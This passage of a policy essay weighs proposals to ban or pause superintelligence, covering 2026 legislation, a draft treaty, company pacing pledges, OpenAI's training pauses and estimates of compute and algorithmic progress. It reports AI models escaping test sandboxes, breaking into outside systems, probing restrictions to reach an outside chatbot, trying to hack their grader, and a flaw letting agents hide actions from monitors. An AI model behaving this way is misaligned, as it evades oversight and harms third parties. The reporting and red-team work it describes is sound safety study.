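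More than 70 MPs and peers, among them 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that bills from individual members rarely become law and judges this one unlikely to get much further without government backing.

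Burnham has since moved somewhat closer to the bill's supporters. At the start of December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for an international agreement that people must always retain control over AI, and promised to pursue it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He warned specifically about AI that improves itself without human direction. ControlAI's draft would make developing such AI a crime. His own proposal relies on transparency, independent checks and the ability to intervene when a system goes wrong.

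In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill would prohibit AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train or modify such systems, or deploy any they had not already released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty".

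Neither chamber has passed the bill. Both versions went to committees, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the original sponsors, wants the pause and the ban to top the party's agenda from the first day.

The votes for a ban would still be hard to find. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives in the new Congress. An AI bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible because several Republicans also want action. Overriding a veto by President Trump, who opposes binding regulation, would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. The Sanders and Casar ban is also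 not among the three serious bills on frontier AI that Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count before Congress in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would let a new regulator block dangerous models.

### Why its supporters are in a hurry

Miotti answered the barn argument in Persuasion in June 2026, writing that it is not too late, but that "the window to act is narrow, and it is closing". There is still time to act because advanced AI depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, ASML in the Netherlands is the only firm that builds the machines needed to make them, and NVIDIA designs most of them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

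Miotti expects this advantage to disappear as algorithms improve and chips become smaller and more efficient. Within a few years, building superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could monitor them. Inspectors also have to find the chips already sold, and governments that recognise the military value of superintelligence may start building secret facilities. Investment in AI and dependence on it already make a halt costly, and both keep growing.

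Scher and colleagues give another reason not to wait. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous system, governments need only control training. Once one exists, they must also control how people use it, which means monitoring far more computers. They would also have to control the use of an AI that could do most AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms and so undermine the limits on hardware.

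These are good reasons to act quickly, but they also support part of the opposing argument. If monitoring will become impossible within a few years, there is a point of no return, after which the barn argument will be right. Miotti and Amodei therefore disagree about when that point comes. Amodei thinks it probably passed decades ago, whereas Miotti puts it in the near future.

The dispute is easier to investigate because it depends on facts about computation and chips. Anyone who believes it is not too late should be able to describe what would make it too late. Miotti, and Scher and colleagues, say that point comes when a dangerous system no longer requires a large, traceable data centre. The leading models still require one, although nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

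A year ago, Scher and colleagues said their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, so by late 2026 a training run at their upper limit could produce a model roughly as capable as one that needed as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 when they wrote. They would presumably want a lower limit now. Campaigners who say time is running out also risk leading their own supporters to conclude, after a few years without a treaty, that it is too late.

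### Where to draw the line

In November 2026 the American magazine Reason charged that the Sanders bill would criminalise today's AI. The charge has some basis. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the bill would prohibit superintelligence as well as any system that shows certain precursor traits, including evading shutdown commands, recursive self-improvement, launching unauthorised cyberattacks and improving the design of weapons of mass destruction.

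Existing models have already broken into real computer systems. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* recounts OpenAI's disclosure in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

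Read literally, the Sanders bill might well outlaw systems that companies already run. The summary from Sanders's office suggests a milder reading, in which the new department would supervise companies as they remove a model's dangerous abilities, and they could presumably keep the rest of the model. Removing those abilities may be hard, because a model that is good at finding and repairing software flaws has much of the skill needed to exploit them. The pause would also cover older models than the word "advanced" implies. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twice the threshold of 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

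ControlAI's definition has a similar weakness. A model that can break into classified systems can arguably "circumvent" an intelligence service, so a strict court might decide that superintelligence already exists. The clause on automated research is easier to apply. It covers AI that shapes the aims or methods of research without human approval before each important stage. A laboratory could comply by having people approve each stage, although they might end up approving work they no longer understood.

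Scher and colleagues avoid most of this vagueness by counting operations. They would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Laws often use substitutes like this. A country needs a voting age, for example, even though people's judgement doesn't suddenly change when they turn eighteen. But a limit on computation prohibits many harmless models, and a clever developer might still build a dangerous one below the limit.

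So a government can set a limit, but it has to set it well short of superintelligence. Under the draft treaty, nobody could train a new general-purpose model on the scale of the leading ones of 2025 without a special exemption. This is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that a ban would not affect the development of other AI for defence and economic competitiveness. Supporters of a ban can truthfully promise that people will keep the AI they have and get better specialised tools, but they probably can't promise much better general-purpose ones.

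### Surveillance and force

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 in November 2026 to ban superintelligence. Mayor Kerry Thomson announced a veto because it was unclear how the city would identify violations and because enforcement might require the city to monitor private digital activity (Indiana Public Media, *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, 2026). Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, conceded that it was unenforceable for now but hoped it would encourage other cities to act.

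A city has no power over chip factories or foreign data centres, so its difficulties are a poor guide to those a national government would face. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would watch large clusters of chips, and the owner of a gaming computer would notice nothing. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but the limit they propose is 16. To find the small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and police investigations, and would surely miss some.

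The restrictions on research would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments would interview these people and gather intelligence on them, possibly for decades, to make sure they were not doing it. This would affect a small share of the population, but it would be a serious intrusion on people whose work has until now been legal and well paid.

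Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course threatens freedom more, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence might have unrivalled economic and military power. They estimate that between one and ten people would have that control. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts publication of nuclear research. The comparison with the present course should persuade anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but people who think superintelligence is a fantasy will see only the loss of freedom.

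The same difficulty is more serious when enforcement involves force. Countries in the agreement would deny AI chips to those outside it, and would first respond to a forbidden project with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to disrupt the project. Miotti likewise wants a coalition of strong countries to back its agreements with "credible deterrence". Cutting off chips to a small country might work without violence, but an attack on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war.

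Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be about as dangerous as a full-scale nuclear exchange, and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Danger on that scale could justify governments in taking considerable risks to stop it. But even a small risk of war would be unjustified if Jerry Kaplan is right that extinction by AI is about as likely as an alien landing. The objection to force is therefore mostly a disagreement about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

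The objection to surveillance would get stronger if the restrictions on research failed. Scher and colleagues warn that if research continued to bring a threefold improvement each year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

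## The case for slowing what cannot be stopped

Someone who doubts that governments will ever agree to ban superintelligence can still care about when it arrives, who builds it and how well its builders can control it by then. The view that superintelligence will probably come, but should come later or under better conditions, has become common, even among the heads of leading AI companies.

If delay is possible and useful, step (4) of the barn argument fails, because an effort that does not prevent superintelligence can still gain time. Farmers who cannot save a burning barn still have good reason to slow the fire while they lead the animals out. Similarly, delaying superintelligence helps only if people use the time to prepare and the method of delay does not cause serious harm elsewhere.

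### A plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. On 9 July 2026 it published a 90-page sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?*, the subtitle is "The least bad plan we currently know of".

The plan is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the two countries lead an international agreement against AI systems that design their successors without human oversight. Between 2030 and 2035 they limit AI to the level of top human experts. They then maintain a pause until 2040, while researchers work on alignment, before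 letting companies go on to superintelligence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, explained in Axios' *First look* that if superintelligence arrives later, society has more time to prepare and to solve the problems it brings. Companies would have to disclose "everything but the model weights", so outsiders could check their safety work and a company could not easily hide a dangerous discovery.

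Daily life would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a slowdown in which the economy grows extraordinarily and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, would have kept new general-purpose models below the level of 2025's leading models.

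That makes the AI Futures Project's plan easier to sell but also riskier. An AI as good as the top human experts would be as good as the top AI researchers, so for years the agreement would be almost the only thing keeping such systems from building superintelligence. An agreement in 2029 could also come too late if AI progress has sped up as much since the summer of 2026 as some company heads believe. Kokotajlo admits that governments will probably not listen, but thinks it is still good to recommend what would work.

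### The companies ask for brakes

Later in July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

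Peter Wildeford, the head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signatories and said that they wanted the ability to pause later, with a third party to confirm that everyone was complying, rather than a pause itself. The request is modest, but it makes little sense for anyone who believes that the speed of AI development is beyond human control.

About six weeks later, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must slow how quickly they make their models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, and a group of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months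 a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or significantly deceive people, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models had become, in his view, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now believes even an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

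Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees to check its safety practices. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too.

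Amodei still opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes speed limits that would make a company wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it to help build the next one. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that he recommended a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

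A fixed wait matters more as AI research gets faster. If a company needs six months to build each new model, a 14-day wait adds only about 8% to the time. If AI reduces the work to one month, the same wait adds nearly half, and a 90-day wait makes each cycle four times as long. Even if the research took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait only four. A 14-day wait would therefore do little to slow present progress, but it would be a substantial obstacle to an explosion. It would not stop a company from continuing to improve its models with the help of older ones.

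Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move more staff to security and monitoring, and that they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He can therefore order a delay at his own company without believing in a general pause.

His motives are open to question, since a company near the front stands to gain if everyone else slows down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took the September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's public share sale. The proposal may reduce the risk even if it is self-interested, but outsiders have good reason to want the evaluators in place before they trust it.

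### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had already tried slowing down by the time Amodei wrote his essay. In its published safety policy, quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of any model at the critical risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities.

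According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the Hugging Face break-in the company blocked frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then allowed each type of work to resume once that work was safe. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

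During this time OpenAI isolated its riskiest work more thoroughly from the internet and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. Monitoring required roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If a top-priority alert went off and staff could not rule out a real breach within 30 minutes, they were supposed to stop the activity.

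OpenAI said that the new security standards had imposed great costs and delays on its research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said it did not need to slow down. Even so, OpenAI does not seem to have fallen far behind. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after it announced the pause.

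The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when OpenAI had asked a model to find obscure information without using the live internet. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that the model ran out of useful searches and began probing the restrictions. It reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with the task. The improvements made in August detected the problem, but the automatic shutdown failed. Staff stopped the model by hand two and a half hours after the alert, missing the company's 30-minute target.

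This time OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them break out of their restricted environments and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

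Some of the changes lasted. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company now trained its frontier models without live internet access. Staff have to make a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, and each model needs a safety review before employees can use it and another before its public release. OpenAI also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's standards.

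The two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, so they are weak evidence that anyone could delay superintelligence for ten years. They show that a leading company can stop its most valuable work, repair specific faults, and start again without collapsing. Pauses suit security work because engineers can test whether a repair works, whereas alignment research may not produce results on any schedule. The repairs also need independent checks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

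### What a delay might be worth

The value of a longer delay depends on how large the risk is and how quickly safety work reduces it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people if it arrived today, and that each extra year of safety work would cut the remaining risk by a tenth. The risk would be 18% after one year, 16.2% after two years, and 20% × 0.9⁵, or about 11.8%, after five years. The five-year delay would reduce the risk by 8.2 percentage points, saving about 655 million lives in expectation.

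If a safe superintelligence would save 30 million lives a year by curing diseases, waiting five years would mean 150 million deaths it would have prevented. The true number would be a little lower, because the AI might kill everyone instead of curing diseases. The delay would still save about 505 million lives overall.

| Delay | Risk on arrival | Expected lives saved by lower risk | Lives lost by waiting | Net benefit |
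|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18.0% | 160 million | 30 million | 130 million |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 655 million | 150 million | 505 million |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 1,042 million | 300 million | 742 million |
| 16 years | 3.7% | 1,304 million | 480 million | 824 million |
| 30 years | 0.8% | 1,532 million | 900 million | 632 million |

Each year of safety work removes less risk than the one before, while the loss from each year of waiting stays the same. In this example the best delay is 16 years, and any delay longer than about 53 years would be worse than none.

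The result depends heavily on how quickly safety research progresses. If each year of work cut the remaining risk by about 2% instead of 10%, the lives saved by a five-year delay would roughly equal the 150 million lost. Nobody has measured the real rate. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. That could mean that researchers could learn a great deal in a few extra years, or that the problem is too hard for a few years to help.

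The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about the subject, published a more elaborate analysis in early 2026. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary human mortality. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes Bostrom's answer to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is that "one could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

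Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the benefits and harms to people who already exist. In his simplest model, people choose between building superintelligence and never having it. If the average person has about 40 years left and could expect 1,400 in a world with superintelligence, building it offers a longer life on average as long as the chance of survival is above 40 in 1,400. By this reckoning, a 97% risk of catastrophe would be acceptable.

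That conclusion is hard to believe. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the share of humanity expected to die, so by the same arithmetic it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people today to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

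The model is also a poor guide to whether people should wait, because it compares superintelligence now with superintelligence never. Someone who dies during a five-year delay loses the same 1,400 years as someone who dies in a catastrophe, so the length of those future lives largely cancels out of the comparison. On the simplest count, an extra year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of humanity that superintelligence would have saved that year. In the invented example, that share is 30 million out of 8 billion, or just under 0.4%.

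Bostrom's fuller models do allow for progress in safety. In many of them, the best course is to move quickly until AI reaches roughly human-level general ability, then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay, presumably because old and sick people are the least able to wait.

In a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom cautions that he has set aside the impersonal case, which would give weight to people not yet born, and other important factors. Including future people favours delay, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, while waiting a few years would not harm most of them. If the invented example included just one future generation of 8 billion, the five-year delay would break even if safety work cut the risk by only about 1% of what remains each year.

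### How a delay could do harm

Waiting may itself increase the danger, because a pause can create an overhang, a stock of chips or methods that builds up and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. The calculation so far does not include this risk.

Suppose governments forbid large training runs for three years but restrict nothing else. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, developers would then need only 1/27 as much computation to reach the same ability. If the number of chips also doubled each year (another invented figure), there would be eight times as many. When the pause ended, someone could train a model with the equivalent of 216 times as much computing power as the last one trained before it. Without the pause, companies would have built several models in between, and researchers could have noticed problems while they were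 still small. In the example of a five-year delay, a jump that raised the risk from 11.8% to 18.1% would cancel the benefit of waiting.

Governments can reduce an overhang by lifting the limits gradually. Companies would also buy fewer chips if they were not allowed to use them for training, and researchers would discover fewer methods if they could not try them at scale. The overhang from a short pause is negligible, because methods that improve threefold a year improve by only about 4% in two weeks.

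The AI Futures Project's plan is more exposed to a breakthrough in methods, because it would let computing power keep growing while trying to hold back improvements in methods. In the discussion of the project's announcement, one reader observed that a simple breakthrough would then have much larger effects, because so many chips would be available to exploit it. Another participant preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let methods keep improving more slowly, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years by itself. The risk is that methods could improve until hardware too small to monitor was enough to build advanced AI.

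A slowdown could also let a less careful developer take the lead. Suppose that a reckless company would run a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that it could finish first only if careful companies spent five years on safety. With the invented numbers, the delay would do more harm than good if it gave the reckless company more than about a 22% chance of winning. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the simplest version of this objection when he said that America can't pause because China won't. The objection is strong against a long pause by one company or country, but much weaker against one that every major developer observes.

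A delay at the wrong time may achieve very little. If safety researchers need advanced models to experiment on, as Amodei believes, ten years without new models might teach them less than two years with AI that is nearly dangerous. This favours moving fairly quickly now and slowing down later, which is also the best policy in many of Bostrom's models. But it means stopping when the temptation to continue is greatest. Nobody knows exactly where the dangerous level is, so a company that waits for the ideal moment to stop might recognise it only after it has passed.

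The lost benefits could be very large, which is partly why MacAskill opposes a long delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But the invented figure of 30 million lives a year is generous, since it is roughly half of all deaths worldwide. Even if superintelligence prevented every death, a five-year delay in the example would lose about 300 million lives and save 655 million. Much of the benefit might also come without superintelligence. AI at the level of top human experts, which the AI Futures Project would allow, could do a great deal of medical research, and only the lives that such AI could not have saved should count against the delay.

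A more serious worry is that a pause would not end when it should. If developers have to show that a system is safe before building it, they may never be able to, because they cannot test something that does not exist. Officials would be blamed for a disaster but not for cures that nobody discovered, so they would have little reason to allow the system to be built. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In the example, though, a 30-year delay would still be much better than none, so this worry would justify going ahead immediately only if the overrun were extremely long or the initial risk were much lower.

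### Why supporters of a ban are dissatisfied

Slowing down does not satisfy people who want a ban, because the danger remains. In the example, the risk after a five-year delay is still 11.8%, or about 945 million expected deaths. Few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing, even if last year's planes were much more dangerous.

The risk might also be far higher than 20%. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan put the probability of extinction or a loss of human control at 98% if the leading laboratories continue roughly as they are. At that level, safety work that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would still leave a 58% risk after five years. This critic would rather dissolve the laboratories, and objects that the plan does not punish researchers for spreading new discoveries. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting what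 researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe.

Another critic suspects people may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the moon. If so, a ten-year delay would be nearly useless. The critic would wait much longer and use the time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do. The author answered that a large increase in intelligence across the whole population would be almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60.

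The AI Futures Project includes an option of this kind, Plan S, which would delay superintelligence for decades. One author wrote that it might be better than Plan A. The main argument for the shorter delay is that any agreement is likely to break down eventually, and the race would then resume. If an agreement lasts only 12 years, a plan that gets alignment research well ahead in ten is better than one that needs 40. The case for stopping is much stronger if an agreement could last 40 years, at least while alignment remains unsolved.

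## Does existing AI make more powerful AI unavoidable?

To build a more capable model than today's, a company needs chips, electricity, training data, training methods, and researchers who can improve those methods. Step (3) of the barn argument is right, and more powerful AI follows from what people have already built, if existing models supply all of this to anyone who copies them or make the scarce inputs unnecessary. If some inputs stay scarce, governments can still withhold them.

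### What a copied model supplies

Someone who downloads the weights of a leading open-weight model gets the result of an expensive training run for free. They can run the model, train it further, have it write code for their experiments, or train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.

A downloaded model doesn't come with the chips or electricity needed to run it, and usually doesn't include the training data. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, is a good way to catch up with the original but rarely a good way to surpass it, because the new model tends to inherit the original's limits. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, developers can get past those limits by having a model make many attempts and rewarding the successful ones, but that takes a great many chips. A copied model therefore gives its new owner a head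 start and can help with research, but the owner still has to get chips, the most expensive input, elsewhere.

Step (2), that nobody can withdraw powerful AI, does not hold for closed models, which are the most capable. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind them, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Theft could change this. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) warns that China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace human researchers, and maybe the weights too.

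In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The short lag that people often cite as proof that restraint is hopeless is the time a follower needs to reach a point that a leader has already reached. Followers know that the ability is possible, can often read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. If the leaders stopped, followers would lose these advantages once they caught up, and would have to do the slower work of advancing on their own.

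A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. If the leaders double their pace and the followers stay six months behind, the followers are missing twice as much progress as before. Open-weight models could fall further behind the frontier in ability even if the lag stayed the same.

### Where the chips are

Chips are hard to obtain partly because of money and partly because the industry depends on TSMC and ASML. According to *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026), Google's parent company expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026. A government could start tracking where next year's chips are going by monitoring a handful of factories.

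Chips are harder to track after that. The United States restricts which AI chips companies may sell to China, but some get there anyway. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* that on 3 December 2026 Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate hearing he now believed smugglers were moving computers that contain the company's chips. He said NVIDIA had complied with the export rules. His testimony is useful evidence because tighter controls would probably reduce NVIDIA's sales, but it does not show how many chips have been smuggled.

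Smuggling shows that chips get past the current controls. It is weaker evidence against the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose, because their inspectors would keep visiting the chips where they run, whereas a customs officer may see a crate only once. To train a frontier model, smugglers would have to gather thousands of chips in one place or link several sites with very good connections. A few hundred missing chips would hardly matter today, but they would matter a great deal if that became enough to train such a model.

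### The same ability from less computation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. That is twice the rate Scher and colleagues used, and the difference compounds, so it grows large within a few years.

Recent models fit the higher estimate better. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) described large gains that year on tests with easily checked answers. The best systems went from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields. Developers achieved these gains largely by using reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning, rather than through larger training runs.

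In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. That is less than five times the outside estimate for GPT-4, a far less capable model. A law that covered only training runs above 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic used, so a regulator could not safely rely on outside estimates.

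The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public contest, illustrates how this progress happens. Volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on standardised hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that they cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, in 82 steps that made training 33 times faster overall. This took about two years, so training became nearly six times faster each year, close to the rate Ho and colleagues found for much larger models.

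METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work. The figure is very uncertain, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. If it held throughout, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. That is worrying for anyone who hopes to ban this sort of research, since work on that scale doesn't require a large institution. But the contest uses a tiny model, and methods that work on tiny models often work less well on large ones. Testing them properly requires large experiments, which is presumably one reason Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

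### How long a limit on chips would last

Suppose a government limits chips to stop developers from training a dangerous ability that takes 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip then performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so the training takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could do it with 29,000 chips in 100 days.

At 2025 prices, 29,000 H100 chips would cost about $900 million. If each chip and its cooling drew 1.4 kilowatts, the whole set would draw about 40 megawatts. Few organisations could afford to buy and run that many chips, and even fewer could do so secretly.

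The table gives the number of chips that would produce the same ability in 100 days if methods kept improving at different rates.

| Yearly reduction in computation needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| Twofold | 14,500 | 3,600 | 900 |
| Threefold | 9,600 | 1,070 | 120 |
| Sixfold | 4,800 | 134 | 4 |

After three years of sixfold annual progress, 134 chips would be enough, costing about $4 million and using less than 200 kilowatts. If a ban on research cut progress to twofold a year, a developer would need about 3,600 chips, at a cost of more than $100 million. Intelligence agencies would have a much better chance of finding that many chips.

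The 16 chips that the draft agreement would leave undeclared could complete this training run after a little over four years at sixfold progress, or almost eleven years at twofold. Chips also improve, and Scher and colleagues' figure for an H100 is two and a half times the one used in this calculation. With their figure, the chips could complete the run about half a year earlier at sixfold progress and more than a year earlier at twofold.

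So a limit on chips alone can lose its effect within a single presidential term. This is the best technical argument for step (3) because it doesn't depend on assumptions about rivals or human weakness. Published methods and existing chips would be enough to build more powerful AI if people kept improving the methods.

The calculation probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen. The sixfold rate comes from a period when companies had a growing supply of chips for experiments, which a limit would take away. The rate also describes how quickly the computation needed for an ability falls once somebody has it, and superintelligence might take far more computation at first. If it took 10²⁸ operations, a developer would need 2.9 million chips today and about 13,400 after three years at the sixfold rate, which is still a very large data centre.

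Slowing research is therefore at least as important as limiting chips, and it is feasible only if few people can do the research. Scher and colleagues put the number at tens of thousands at most. If an AI could do the work, the number of human researchers would matter much less. Anyone with a copy of that AI and enough chips to run it would have a research team, so existing AI would supply the research labor that a ban is meant to restrict.

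### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR reviewed scores for unreleased models, training and efficiency records, and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

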